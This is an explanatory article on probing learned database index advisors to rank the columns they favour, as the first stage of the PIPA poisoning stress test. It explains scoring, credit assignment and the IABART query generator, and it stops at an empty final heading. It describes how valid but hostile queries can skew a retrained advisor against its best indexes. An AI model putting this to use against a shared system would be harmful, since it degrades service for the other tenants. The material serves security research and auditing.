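# Inferring a machine-learning advisor's preferences from its answers to chosen queries

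## The advisor, the prober and what each can see

A machine-learning advisor is a trained model that takes a task and recommends one or more options. Someone can learn which options it tends to favour by submitting chosen tasks, seeing what it recommends and finding out how well the recommendations work. This gradual process is called probing, and the best-documented case comes from databases. Suppose a supplier's franchisees all run their business on the same cloud software, which makes them tenants of one shared database. A trained model called an index advisor looks at the queries they send and recommends how to arrange the database to run those queries faster. The operator periodically retrains the model on recent queries. One hostile franchisee has no special rights, but it can submit queries like everyone else, and its queries also go into the training data.

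*Robustness of Updatable Learning-based Index Advisors against Poisoning Attack* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes this situation to motivate PIPA (Probing-Injecting Poisoning Attack), a stress test that first works out what an index advisor favours and then uses that knowledge to spoil the advisor's training. The franchisee is hypothetical, and the paper reports no attack on a live system, but the damage in its opening example was measured. Hostile queries making up 1% of the training workload raised the cost of the ordinary queries by 20%.

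### Indexes and the programs that choose them

A relational database keeps its data in tables. To find one customer's orders, it can read the whole orders table, or it can use an index, a separate sorted structure that leads from a value in a column to the rows containing it. An index is usually a B-tree, in which the number of steps to reach a value grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. An index can also cover several columns in a fixed order, as a telephone book sorts by surname and then by first name. The first column matters most because the database has to search by it first.

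Indexing everything would be a mistake, because each index takes up storage and the database must update the affected indexes whenever someone inserts or changes a row. Licks and Meneguzzi (2020) point out in *Automated Database Indexing Using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that badly chosen indexes waste space, slow down updates, and can even harm the queries they were meant to help.

Choosing a good set of indexes is hard because there are many candidates and the indexes in a set affect one another's value. In *Unsupervised Database Optimization*, Koßmann (2022) counted 53 relevant single-column indexes and 29,088 relevant four-column ones for TPC-H, a standard benchmark with 8 tables and 61 columns. For a single table with 344 columns from SAP's business software, he counted more than 40 million three-column candidates. In *An Index Advisor Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lan,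 Bao and Peng (2020) give the example of a query for all rows where column a is below 10 or column b is below 10. An index on either column alone does not help, but the two together do.

The task has a compact formal statement, here in Koßmann's version. A workload is a set of N queries, where query n runs f_n times. Write c_n(I) for the cost of running query n once when the set of indexes I exists, and M(I) for the storage that the set takes up. The advisor looks for the set I that makes the total cost

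C(I) = f_1·c_1(I) + f_2·c_2(I) + … + f_N·c_N(I)

as small as possible while M(I) stays within a budget B. Some advisors limit the number of indexes instead of their size. In PIPA's experiments the limit was four.

The advisor takes a workload and returns a short list of columns, or column combinations, to index. In the opening example of Zheng and colleagues, it recommended two indexes, one on the part number in the order lines and one on the order number. They reduced the workload's execution cost from 1,224,504 to 917,628, or by about 25%. The reward for a recommendation is the share of execution cost it saves.

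*Breaking It Down* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of seventeen index advisors, divides an advisor into three parts. One lists candidate indexes, another selects from the list, and a third estimates how much each index would help. The estimates mostly come from "what-if" calls, in which the advisor has the database's query optimizer, the component that plans how to run a query, estimate how much work a query would take if a certain index existed, without building the index. If the advisor filters a column out of the candidate list, that column never appears in a recommendation, and an outsider can't tell whether it was filtered out or the advisor preferred something else.

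Older advisors select indexes by fixed heuristics. Given the same workload and data, such an advisor returns the same indexes regardless of the queries it processed before, so a poisoner cannot influence it through past queries. Learned advisors derive their selection rule from training workloads, which can improve results. On the Join Order Benchmark, a set of 113 queries over film data, Zhou and colleagues found that the learned advisor SWIRL reduced query costs by 37.48%, compared with an average of 26.30% for heuristic advisors. They also found that the results of learned advisors varied about two and a half times as much, and that heuristic advisors handled workload drift better.

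### The four advisors in the PIPA tests

The PIPA paper tests four learned advisors, all of which use reinforcement learning. Each advisor tries out indexes, receives a reward that depends on how much they help, and adjusts its future choices.

DQN, the advisor of Lan and colleagues, is named after the deep Q-network, an algorithm that trains a neural network to predict the long-run reward of each available action. Five hand-written rules first select candidate indexes based on the columns that the workload's queries join on, filter by and sort by. The network then adds one index at a time, taking into account those already chosen. Koßmann notes that the original design has no representation of the workload, so a model trained for one workload does not carry over to another.

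DRLindex, which Zahra Sadri and colleagues designed in 2020 for databases spread over several machines, also uses a deep Q-network but recommends only single-column indexes. Its input does represent the workload, with a matrix that marks which query uses which column and counts of how often the queries use each column. The input also includes a measure of how many distinct values each column holds. The reward is one divided by the execution cost.

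*DBA bandits* (Perera, Oetomo and colleagues, 2020) presents DBAbandit, which builds the indexes it picks, runs the queries and measures the time instead of trusting the optimizer's estimates. Optimizers commonly assume that values are spread evenly and that columns are independent, and real data often breaks both assumptions. The reward for an index is the time it saves compared with scanning the whole table, minus the time it took to build. In the paper's tests on shifting and unpredictable workloads, DBAbandit gave speed-ups of up to 75% over a commercial tuning tool.

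SWIRL is the advisor that Koßmann developed with two colleagues. Its learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, adjusts the probabilities of the possible actions directly. SWIRL learns in advance on many workloads randomly assembled from representative queries, and then recommends indexes for a new workload almost instantly. Koßmann reports solutions within 3% of the optimum. Action masking restricts each choice to the indexes that are valid at that point, for instance those that still fit the budget.

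The PIPA experiments do not include two newer designs. The one in *Leveraging Dynamic and Heterogeneous Workload Knowledge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) improves on SWIRL's results by about 10% with roughly a third less training. *AutoIndexer* (2025) addresses the difficulty that SWIRL-type advisors have with very large workloads.

The four advisors also differ in how they arrive at an answer. SWIRL, a one-off advisor, maps a workload straight to a list of indexes once it is trained. Zheng and colleagues call the other three trial-based, meaning that they try many sets of indexes on each workload before choosing one. In the experiments, DQN and DRLindex made 400 trials for each workload, and DBAbandit, which converges faster, made 20. A one-off advisor's answer comes directly from its trained parameters, but a trial-based advisor's answer also depends on a new search that uses those parameters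 only as a starting point, so a prober learns somewhat less from it about the effects of training.

The line between the two types is not very firm. Zhou and colleagues, whose team shares three authors with the PIPA paper, group DRLindex with SWIRL among the advisors that learn offline and then answer directly. The PIPA paper notes that DQN, DRLindex and DBAbandit all become one-off advisors if the operator takes the result of the first trial. An advisor's type therefore seems to depend as much on how the operator runs it as on how its designers built it.

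### What the prober sees

PIPA assumes black-box access (its term is "opaque-box"), so the prober cannot see inside the advisor. The prober knows the schema, which is the list of tables and columns and how they fit together, and can submit any workload. It then sees which indexes the advisor recommends and the execution cost of its own workload both with those indexes and without any. It needs both execution costs to work out the reward.

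The prober does not know the advisor's learning algorithm or parameters, or which candidates the advisor's filter lets through. It cannot see the training data or other users' queries. It also has no access to the private contents of the tables, so it works with its own data. It cannot intervene in training by reporting a false reward or forcing the choice of an index. It can at most submit valid queries that may later end up in a training set.

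It is reasonable to assume that the prober knows the schema. Business software sold as a service comes with its tables already defined. Koßmann observes that thousands of customers may run similar workloads on similar schemas, so a tenant knows roughly what its neighbours' tables look like.

It is a stronger assumption that the prober can see the advisor's recommendations. In *Learned Systems Security*, Schuster, Zhou and colleagues (2022) surveyed databases and other systems that use machine learning internally, and they stress that an attacker usually cannot see the model's decisions, only that some things run faster or slower. Timing can still reveal a lot, though much less than a list of recommended indexes would. In one of their demonstrations, the attacker could reliably tell from how long a query took whether someone had run that query before.

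Other components are more open. *PACE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attacks a model that predicts how many rows a query will return, and its attacker reads the predictions with the ordinary "Explain" command. How much a hostile tenant can see therefore depends a good deal on the product. PIPA's assumptions fit an evaluator or staff member with access to the advisor's input and output better than they fit an outsider who only rents space in the database. PIPA calls the prober an "evaluator", although its motivating story is about an attacker.

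### What a preference ranking is good for

The prober tries to produce a preference ranking, which orders the columns by how strongly the advisor tends to favour them across many workloads. PIPA requires only the order, and the numbers behind it would be hard to determine from outside the advisor.

With the ranking, an attacker can choose which columns to make the advisor rate lower instead of guessing. The top-ranked columns are probably the ones that serve the real users best, since training has rewarded the advisor for picking them. PIPA's second stage generates queries that run well with an index on a middle-ranked column and gain less from one on the top column. Retraining on a mixture that contains these queries teaches the advisor to rate its best option lower and a mediocre one higher.

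An auditor can use the same ranking legitimately, to learn what the advisor relies on regardless of the workload. Some of these preferences will be sensible, such as favoring columns whose values each match few rows, and some may be side effects of the design, such as a filter that excludes certain columns in advance. Zheng and colleagues say a ranking can reflect both. An operator could also compare rankings from before and after each retraining to see what changed.

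Probing for preferences is related to several better-known attacks on machine-learning models and is easily confused with them. In model extraction, the attacker uses a model's answers to build a substitute that behaves like it. The attack in *PACE* begins with extraction. It compares the hidden model's performance with that of several candidate types, guesses the type, and trains a copy on the hidden model's answers. The attacker can then study the copy as if it had full access to the original. Extraction research in its present form began in 2016 with *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, in which Florian Tramèr and colleagues copied models behind the commercial prediction services of Amazon and BigML. A preference prober seeks much less than a copy. It produces a ranking, which isn't enough to predict what the advisor will recommend for a particular workload.

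Poisoning means harming a model by adding chosen examples to the data on which its operator trains or updates it. PIPA's second stage is an unusually constrained poisoning attack. Much of the earlier work lets the attacker attach wrong labels or false rewards to the examples, whereas PIPA's queries are valid, run normally and receive their true rewards. An evasion attack leaves the model unchanged and alters an input so that the model gets it wrong. Probing differs from both attacks because it changes nothing in the advisor, unless the operator retrains on the probing queries, and does not need the advisor to make a mistake.

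### Choosing under uncertainty, and the probing loop

Probing takes time and computation, because someone has to run each workload, so the prober has a probing budget, which limits the number of rounds and the number of queries in each. The multi-armed bandit problem, named after a row of slot machines, is about how to use a limited number of tries. A player faces several arms, each with an unknown average reward, and can learn about an arm only by pulling it. The player can exploit, by pulling the arm that has given the best average reward so far, or explore, by pulling an arm they know little about, which may waste a turn or reveal a better arm. A common rule scores each arm by its estimated reward plus a bonus that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate, and pulls the arm with the highest score. DBAbandit chooses its indexes by a rule of this kind, except that it pulls a whole set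 of arms at once. Perera and colleagues prove that its average shortfall per round against a near-optimal choice shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. The model also loosely fits the prober, with columns as the arms and a query aimed at a column as a pull. The fit is loose because the prober wants to get the order of the columns right, even if its queries bring little reward along the way.

PIPA's prober works in rounds, and each round has three steps:

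1. It picks a few columns at random, according to its current sampling probabilities, and writes a query that an index on those columns should speed up. It repeats this until it has a full workload.
2. It submits the workload, notes which columns the advisor recommends and what share of the cost they save, and credits the recommended columns with that saving.
3. It adjusts the sampling probabilities, so that columns with little credit so far become more likely targets in the next round, apart from those that look useless as indexes.

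At the start, every column has the same chance. The main experiments allowed 20 rounds, with 18 queries per round on TPC-H and 90 on TPC-DS, a larger benchmark with 429 columns. After the last round, the prober sorts the columns by average credit, and the sorted list is its estimate of the advisor's preferences.

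## Turning recommendations and rewards into a ranking

PIPA sorts the columns by their average credit, written K. K is easy to compute, but some of its assumptions can put columns in the wrong order.

### PIPA's preference score

Let P be the number of rounds and I_p the set of indexes that the advisor recommends in round p, with |I_p| for how many there are. Write c_p(I) for the cost of running that round's workload with the indexes I, and c_p(∅) for its cost with none. The reward for the round is

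r_p = 1 − c_p(I_p) / c_p(∅).

Each recommended column receives an equal share, r_p / |I_p|, and every other column receives zero. A column's score is the sum of its credits divided by the number of rounds:

K(column) = (1/P) · Σ r_p / |I_p|, summed over the rounds in which the advisor recommended the column.

Zheng and colleagues present K as an estimate of an average over all possible workloads. In their model, the advisor gives each column a hidden weight for each workload and recommends the columns with the largest weights. The prober sees which columns were recommended but not their weights. If the advisor recommends four of TPC-H's 61 columns, each of the four outweighed the other 57, so a single answer contains 228 comparisons. (Advisors that add one index at a time complicate this, because the fourth index only had to outweigh the rest given the first three.) PIPA records a 1 for each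 recommended column and a 0 for every other column, multiplies by the credit and averages over the rounds. Effects specific to one workload should then average out, provided that the advisor has preferences that hold across workloads.

The attack needs only the order of the columns, because the poisoning stage depends only on which columns rank at the top, in the middle and at the bottom. In the main experiments, the middle group ran from fifth place to a quarter of the way down the list, or about fifteenth place on TPC-H. Swapping the sixth and ninth columns would do no harm, but mistakenly placing the best column in the middle group would make the attack strengthen the index it was meant to weaken.

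PIPA scores only single columns because the prober does not know which multi-column indexes the advisor considers, and there are too many to try. With 61 columns there are 3,660 ordered pairs, but 20 rounds with at most four recommendations each yield at most 80 credits. According to the PIPA paper, little is lost, since the first column largely determines how well a multi-column index performs.

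### A worked example

Suppose an advisor chooses among columns A, B and C, and the prober runs three rounds.

| Round | Recommended | Cost without indexes | Cost with them | Reward | Credit per column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 100 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | A | 100 | 70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | B and C | 100 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Column A scores (0.30 + 0.30)/3 = 0.200, B scores (0.30 + 0.10)/3 = 0.133, and C scores 0.10/3 = 0.033. The estimated order is A, B, C.

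Suppose that A actually produced all of round 1's saving and C all of round 3's. If the scores reflect this, A scores 0.300, B scores 0 and C scores 0.067, so B and C swap places in the ranking. The prober would have seen the same recommendations and costs in either case. Both sets of scores add up to 0.367, the average reward per round, so the rule for sharing credit affects only how that total is divided among the columns.

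### Equal credit within a set

Equal shares are a problem if recommended indexes often contribute unequally, and *DISTILL*, a paper on screening candidate indexes, gives some reason to think they do. On the workloads it examined, about 50–70% of the indexes that looked relevant from the form of a query were spurious, meaning that the optimizer ignored them or they improved performance very little, for example by less than 5%. These were candidates, and an advisor recommends only a few of its candidates, so spurious indexes should be much rarer among recommendations. But when an advisor does recommend one, PIPA gives it as much credit as the index that produced the improvement.

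The two indexes in PIPA's opening example probably contributed unequally to the saving. Together, the indexes on the part number and the order number saved 25.1% of the workload's cost. After the poisoning, the advisor kept the part-number index but replaced the order-number index with one on the customer number, and the saving on the same workload fell to 10.1%. If adding an index never slows a query down, the part-number index alone saves at most 10.1%. So unless the original two indexes reinforced each other, the order-number index accounted for about 15 points or more of the 25.1, compared with the 12.5 it would get if the two were credited equally.

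Some of the error averages out over many rounds. Suppose that column l always saves a fixed share w_l of the cost, and that the savings in a set simply add up. In a set of k columns, l's average credit is then

(w_l + the average total saved by its k − 1 partners) / k.

If every column has partners of similar quality, the order is correct, but the gaps between columns shrink. With four indexes in each set, the gaps are a quarter of their true size, so it takes less noise to change the order. A bigger problem is that the advisor picks the partners. If it regularly recommends a mediocre column alongside an excellent one, the mediocre column shares the excellent one's reward each time, and more rounds of the same kind won't correct this.

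Dividing by |I_p| does not change the order of the columns if an advisor always uses its full allowance of four indexes, because the divisor is then always four.

### Being chosen and being useful

K is the share of rounds in which the advisor recommended the column, multiplied by the column's average credit in those rounds. A column that the advisor recommends in ten rounds out of twenty, for a credit of 0.02 each time, scores 0.01. A column that it recommends once in twenty rounds, for a credit of 0.20, gets the same score, even though the advisor has a stronger tendency to pick the first column.

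The product makes sense for an attacker, because driving a column out of the recommendations hurts other users only if the advisor would otherwise have chosen it and the index would have helped. An auditor should be more careful, because an audit ought to find a habit of recommending a useless column, and K gives that column a score near zero if the advisor recommends it on its own. If the index slows the queries down, the credit is negative, and the column ranks below columns that the advisor never recommended. The prober has both factors, so it can report them separately.

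In the PIPA experiments with TPC-H, the trained DQN advisor gave non-zero weights to only four columns, while the K values were spread more widely. Zheng and colleagues count this in K's favour, and they are right for their purpose, because an attacker cannot use weights that are zero from fifth place down to identify the middle group of columns. But the difference also means that K is not a close estimate of what DQN has learned. K probably also reflects the new search that DQN runs for each workload.

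### What a score of zero means

Because PIPA divides by all P rounds, a score of zero is ambiguous. The advisor may have chosen other columns instead or filtered this one out, or the prober may never have submitted a query for which the column was worth recommending.

On TPC-H, few columns are likely to go untested. Each of the 18 queries in a round targets four columns, so a first round that picks columns with equal probability reaches about 70% of the 61 columns. Zeros are more likely to come from crowding, because such a round targets about forty columns and the advisor may recommend only four.

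TPC-DS is harder because the same 80 credits must cover 429 columns. At least 349 columns therefore score zero. PIPA's middle group extends to about 107th place in this benchmark, so at least 27 of its places go to columns with no credit. The ranking is defined by strictly falling scores, which doesn't determine the order of these tied columns.

A simple remedy is to divide by the number of rounds in which the prober actually targeted the column. If T(column) is that number, the revised score is

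K_T(column) = (sum of the column's credits) / T(column).

Suppose that in the worked example the prober targeted A in all three rounds, B in rounds 1 and 3, and C only in round 3. A then scores 0.60/3 = 0.200, B ties with A at 0.40/2 = 0.200, and C scores 0.10/1 = 0.100. A fourth column that the prober targeted three times without success scores zero. A column that it never targeted has no score, which shows that the prober still has to ask about it.

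The prober wrote the queries, so it can count T without extra probing. However, one lucky round can push a rarely targeted column far up the list, so the count should appear beside the score. The averages can also be biased when the prober chooses targets based on earlier answers. When workloads are as broad as PIPA's, most columns are targets in most rounds, so T is close to P and the remedy changes little. It would help more if each workload targeted only a few columns.

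### Indexes that help only in combination

The query of Lan and colleagues that needs indexes on both a and b, and gains nothing from either alone, is a case of what database researchers call index interaction. Schnaitter, Polyzotis and Getoor (2009), in *Index Interactions in Physical Design Tuning*, define the benefit of an index a, when a set X of indexes already exists, as

benefit(a, X) = cost(X) − cost(X and a).

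Two indexes interact if the benefit of one depends on whether the other exists. In one of the paper's examples, indexes a and b are worth 5 each alone and 100 together. If an advisor recommends both, PIPA gives each 50, which is reasonable because neither achieves much without the other. But it would be a mistake to treat 50 as the value of a alone. When the advisor recommends a without b, a earns only 5, so a's final score depends heavily on how often the advisor recommends them together. A ranking of single columns also doesn't show that removing b would destroy nearly all of a's value.

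Indexes can duplicate each other too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Esc*, a paper on when to stop an index search early, describe two indexes that both begin with the same column. For a query that looks up one value in that column, either index does the whole job and the other adds nothing. For a query that filters on three columns, only the longer index helps, so the two don't interact. To measure this for a given query, the paper writes Δ for the cost that a set of indexes saves and compares the saving of the pair with the two separate savings:

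interaction = [Δ(z1) + Δ(z2) − Δ(z1 and z2)] / [Δ(z1) + Δ(z2) − max(Δ(z1), Δ(z2))].

The result ranges from 0 for independent indexes to 1 for complete duplicates, provided that an index never becomes more useful because others exist. This assumption of diminishing returns is called submodularity. The pair worth 5 each alone and 100 together breaks it, and the formula gives −18.

Schnaitter and colleagues also measured how common interactions are, using TPC-H and the optimizer of IBM's DB2 database. Among 51 indexes that DB2's own advisor recommended, many of them multi-column, 180 of the 1,275 possible pairs interacted by more than 1% of some query's cost. Among 48 single-column indexes on the same columns, at most about 20 of 1,128 pairs did. This supports PIPA's decision to score only single columns, at least on this benchmark. Interactions are hard to predict from the schema, though.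 In one TPC-H query, the strongest interaction was between indexes on two different tables, the order lines and the orders, while overlapping indexes on the supplier table hardly interacted.

The probing budget is too small to score pairs of columns as well. TPC-H's 61 columns form 1,830 pairs, and a recommendation of four indexes contains only six pairs, so 20 rounds would cover at most 120.

### Measuring each index's share

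PIPA uses equal shares partly for convenience. Its prober has its own data and already compares a query's cost under different indexes in the poisoning stage. It could make the same comparison during probing to find out what each recommended index contributes.

The standard rule for dividing a joint reward is the Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games. It pays each member of a set its average added value over all the orders in which the set could be put together. If V(S) is the share of cost that a set S saves, and the advisor recommended a set I of k indexes, the share of index l is

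φ(l) = Σ [|S|! · (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] · [V(S and l) − V(S)],

summed over all subsets S of I that do not contain l. In round 1 of the worked example, the prober would also measure A alone and B alone. If A alone brings the cost down to 40 and B alone leaves it at 100, the formula gives A the whole 0.60 and B nothing. For the pair worth 5 each alone and 100 together, it gives 50 each, the same as PIPA's rule.

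Sharma, Jain and Dhamal (2026), in *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback*, adapt the rule to sets of limited size (the K in their title is the size limit and is unrelated to PIPA's score). Their version averages an option's Shapley share over all full-sized sets that contain it. They prove that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: interchangeable options get equal shares, the shares add up to the right total, the shares of a sum of two games are the sums of the shares, and an option that never adds anything gets nothing. Dividing a set's reward equally meets the first three conditions but not the last.

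A set of four indexes has 16 subsets, counting the empty one. PIPA already measures the cost with no indexes and with all four, which leaves 14. With 18 queries in each of 20 rounds, measuring these would take 5,040 more "what-if" estimates from the optimizer. That seems manageable, since Schnaitter and colleagues' larger analysis needed roughly 10,000 optimizer calls and took about 15 minutes on a dual-core computer in 2009. Sharma and colleagues use a method that needs fewer measurements. They add the members of a set one at a time in random order and credit each with the increase in reward it brings. For PIPA this would take three extra measurements per round, and averaging these credits over random orders gives the Shapley value.

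### When only the total is visible

A tenant in someone else's database may be unable to build indexes or make "what-if" calls, in which case it sees only the saving from the whole set of indexes. Research on combinatorial bandits, in which a player pulls a set of arms each turn, studies this problem as full-bandit feedback. In the easier semi-bandit version, the player also sees what each arm contributed. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial-Multi-Armed-Bandit framework for the Submodular Welfare Problem under Bandit Feedback* (2026) notes that privacy concerns, measurement limits or system design often make the separate contributions impossible to observe.

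The obvious tool is regression. Let x_pl be 1 if the advisor recommended column l in round p and 0 otherwise, and suppose that each round's reward is the sum of fixed contributions w_l plus an error:

r_p = Σ x_pl · w_l + error.

The prober chooses the contributions that minimize the sum of squared errors. If X is the table of the x_pl and r is the list of rewards, the solution is w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀr, if the inverse exists. In the worked example, this gives 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and −0.1 for C. These values reproduce all three rewards exactly, but the negative value for C implies that an index on C makes things worse. The likely cause is the assumption that a column saves the same share in every round, even though the workload differs between rounds. If the prober rules out negative contributions, the best fit becomes 0.333 for A, 0.233 for B and 0 for C.

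Twenty rounds cannot determine 61 contributions, so a real prober would need a penalty on large values. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared contributions to the quantity to be minimised, which changes the solution to w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀr, where I is now the identity matrix. As λ grows, the order of the columns approaches their order by Xᵀr, which is each column's total reward over the rounds in which the advisor recommended it. When all sets have the same size, K gives the same order. PIPA's score is therefore an extreme case of regression with a very heavy penalty, which is defensible with so few rounds.

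A player who can choose the sets does much better. Rejwan and Mansour (2019), in *Top-k Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback*, study the case where the rewards of k arms add up and the player sees only the noisy sum. Treating every set as a separate arm would be hopeless, since 61 columns form 521,855 sets of four. Their method instead takes 2k arms at a time and splits them into halves in several balanced ways, following the rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are all at right angles to one another. With four arms and sets of two, the player measures

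- arms 1 and 3 against arms 2 and 4,
- arms 1 and 2 against arms 3 and 4,
- arms 1 and 4 against arms 2 and 3.

If the arms are worth 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the differences are 0.2, 0.4 and 0, and the total is 0.6. Arm 1 has a plus sign in all four, so its value is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0)/4 = 0.3. The other three values come from the same calculation with different signs. In simulations, this design gave clearly smaller errors than random sets. Rejwan and Mansour also prove that finding a set within ε of the best takes a number of trials at least proportional to n/ε² for n arms, so halving the tolerated error quadruples this minimum.

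The problem gets harder without the assumption that rewards add up. Bandit researchers usually measure regret, the total reward lost over T rounds compared with the best choice. With that assumption, Rejwan and Mansour's algorithm keeps regret roughly proportional to √T. For more general rewards, *Offline Learning for Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) reports that regret often grows like T^(2/3), and that earlier methods often need submodularity even for that. Over 1,000 rounds, the two rates are about 32 and 100, ignoring constants. Sharma and colleagues prove that T^(2/3) is unavoidable when the aim is to select each arm in proportion to its Shapley value, which is somewhat closer to a prober's aim than finding the single best set. Their proof compares two problems that differ only in the value of one set, by a small amount Δ. Each observation of that set provides information proportional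 to Δ², so telling the problems apart takes many observations. Index pairs that help only together violate submodularity as well as additivity, so a prober cannot rely on guarantees that depend on submodularity.

The Hadamard design also requires the prober to choose the sets, but here the advisor chooses them. If the advisor always recommends two columns together, their entries in X are identical, and no calculation on the total rewards, including equal credit and regression, can separate their effects. The prober has to submit a workload that leads the advisor to recommend one column without the other.

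## Writing a query aimed at a chosen option

The prober needs a query that an index on one chosen column would speed up, either to find out how the advisor treats that column or to separate it from another column that the advisor usually recommends with it. The query must also be valid SQL, or the database will reject it. For a product recommender, the counterpart to such a query would be an invented customer history.

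### Why naming the column is not enough

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the orders table, which has a customer number, o_custkey, and an order number, o_orderkey. They wanted queries that an index on the customer number would speed up. SQLsmith, a program that writes random valid queries, produced this one:

SELECT o_custkey FROM orders WHERE o_orderkey < 3

The query returns customer numbers, but the database finds the rows by order number, so the useful index is the one on o_orderkey. An advisor is right to ignore o_custkey here, so a prober who counted the query as a test of o_custkey would draw the wrong conclusion.

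Putting the column in the WHERE clause, which filters the rows, helps but isn't always enough. One of the paper's own examples of a well-aimed query asks for orders with a customer number above 2. Nearly every order meets that condition, so any benefit from an index would have to come from another part of the query, such as its join. Zhou, Lin and colleagues, in *TRAP*, a method for testing index advisors that shares four authors with PIPA, list six changes that can stop indexes from helping a query:

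- a much larger result
- a "not equal" condition
- a range in place of an exact value
- output columns that the filter does not cover
- OR in place of AND
- sorting and grouping by different columns

Larger results and OR conditions accounted for more than 70% of the cases they found.

PIPA sets its query generator a strict goal. Given a set I of n target columns, it should write a query q such that

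c(q, I) ≤ c(q, I′) for every other set I′ of n columns,

where c is the cost of running q on the prober's own data. The target columns must therefore be the best choice for the query, and not merely of some use. An earlier system, LearnedSQLGen, uses reinforcement learning to write queries that meet a cost target. Zheng and colleagues rejected it because it would need a separate model for each combination of columns.

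### How IABART learns to write queries

PIPA's generator is called IABART, short for "index-aware BART". BART is a 2019 language model trained to restore damaged English text. Its encoder reads the damaged text in both directions, and its decoder writes the restored text from left to right. IABART starts from the trained BART and learns to restore sequences that each contain a query, the indexes that suit it, and the reward for building them.

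Zheng and colleagues generated 4,326 training queries with a finite state machine, a set of rules for which words may come next in a query. The machine starts with the FROM clause because the choice of table determines which columns are allowed later. SWIRL then recommended indexes for each query, and the database's optimizer estimated the fraction of the query's cost they would save. This fraction is the reward. It is rounded to two decimals so the model can treat it as one of about a hundred labels instead of calculating a number. A tokenizer splits a name such as customer.c_income into five pieces, which lets the model use familiar words in an unfamiliar name.

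Training consists of three tasks of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, the model fills in a single missing token, which may belong to the query, the indexes or the reward. Next it sees the query and the reward and has to supply all the indexes. Finally it sees only the indexes and the reward and has to write the whole query, which is close to what the prober will ask of it. The loss is the same each time. If the gap runs from position s to position e, it is

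L = −Σ log p(x_t | the damaged sequence and the tokens written so far), summed over t = s, …, e,

where x_t is the correct token at position t. The loss is small when the model gives the correct tokens high probabilities.

In use, the prober supplies the target columns and leaves the query and the reward blank. The decoder ranks possible tokens by probability, and the finite state machine rules out any that would break the grammar. Suppose the decoder has just written "select" and the machine allows only c_income, o_date or c_phone next. If the most probable token is "from", the machine rejects it because none of those names starts that way. The next most probable token, "c", fits two of the names and eliminates o_date. After "_" and "income", only c_income is left. Every finished query is therefore valid SQL, but the machine does nothing to make the target columns the best ones to index.

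### The test on 1,000 queries

To test IABART, Zheng and colleagues had it generate 1,000 new queries, specifying three randomly chosen columns and a random reward for each. SWIRL then recommended indexes for each valid query. Index accuracy is the share of the three requested columns that SWIRL recommended. The printed formula leaves out the division by three, but the stated range of 0 to 1 implies it. The reward error is the root mean squared difference between the requested and estimated rewards, apparently in percentage points.

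| Generator | Valid SQL | Index accuracy | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IABART | 1.00 | 0.73 | 26.26 |
| IABART without the two easier tasks | 1.00 | 0.58 | 37.49 |
| GPT-4 with examples and step-by-step reasoning | 0.94 | 0.68 | 50.75 |
| GPT-4 with examples | 0.97 | 0.61 | 26.66 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 59.79 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 33.06 |
| Simple template: filters on the requested columns only | 1.00 | 0.62 | 30.41 |
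| Best-matching benchmark template | 1.00 | 0.24 | 27.76 |

IABART matched about 2.2 of the three requested columns on average. Its index accuracy is 0.05 higher than that of the best GPT-4 prompt, although the paper's text gives the difference as 0.085. The lead is larger in practice because index accuracy counts only valid queries. If GPT-4's invalid queries count as misses, its accuracy falls from 0.68 to 0.64.

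The simple template's only conditions are filters on the requested columns, yet SWIRL recommended only 62% of those columns. Without its two easier training tasks, IABART does slightly worse than this template, so its whole advantage over the template comes from the graded training. The benchmark templates do badly, probably because they contain other columns worth indexing.

IABART has much less control over the size of the reward. Its error is 26 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and GPT-4 with examples does about as well. This matters little for probing, because the prober leaves the reward blank. A bigger gap in the evidence is that the test used three columns per query, while PIPA's prober asks for four.

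### Newer generators

These versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2023, so the comparison is badly out of date as a measure of what language models can do. More recent systems also give the model feedback on its mistakes and let it try again. *SQLBarber* (Lao and Trummer, 2025) describes a system in which OpenAI's o3-mini writes query templates with blanks for the values. The database returns an error message if a template fails to run, and the model also checks each template against the user's specification. Of 24 templates, 8 were valid at first and only 2 met the specification, but by the fourth attempt all 24 passed both checks. A search procedure then fills in the blanks so that the queries have the desired costs. It matched the target cost distribution exactly on all ten benchmarks, in about 12 minutes on average, and three sample runs cost less than $2 each.

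*ResQ* (Wang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the language model a smaller role. It first plans the joins and other operations, then searches for suitable values, and uses the model mainly to turn the finished plan into SQL. On two sets of 200 queries from a commercial cloud database, its median query missed the target processing time by factors of 1.13 and 1.05. The median miss was 2.31 and 3.66 for an adapted version of SQLBarber, and 5.53 and 8.80 for a method that relied on a language model to rewrite its queries.

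Mehta and Mankodi (2026), in *SynQL*, generate SQL queries without a language model. Their program follows the links between tables and assembles each query from valid parts, with settings for the shape of the joins and the number of filters. They argue that language models invent columns and fall back on simple joins. Much of their evidence comes from GPT-4o and from tests of translating questions into SQL, so it only weakly supports conclusions about how current models write test queries.

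These three systems target costs, running times or the structure of a query, and none accepts a target index. But SQLBarber's loop would be easy to adapt, since the database could also report whether an index on the target column lowers the estimated cost. Current models probably know enough about indexes to use such feedback. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Practical Effectiveness of LLM-Driven Index Tuning on Microsoft SQL Server*, gave GPT-5 the reverse task of choosing indexes for a given query. The best of its five attempts was comparable to the choice of Microsoft's own advisor for about 67% of queries, and for 31% it made the query at least 20% faster than the advisor's choice did. But the attempts varied widely, and the worst were much worse than the advisor's choices. A prober using such a model should check every query before relying on it.

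### What a missed target does to the ranking

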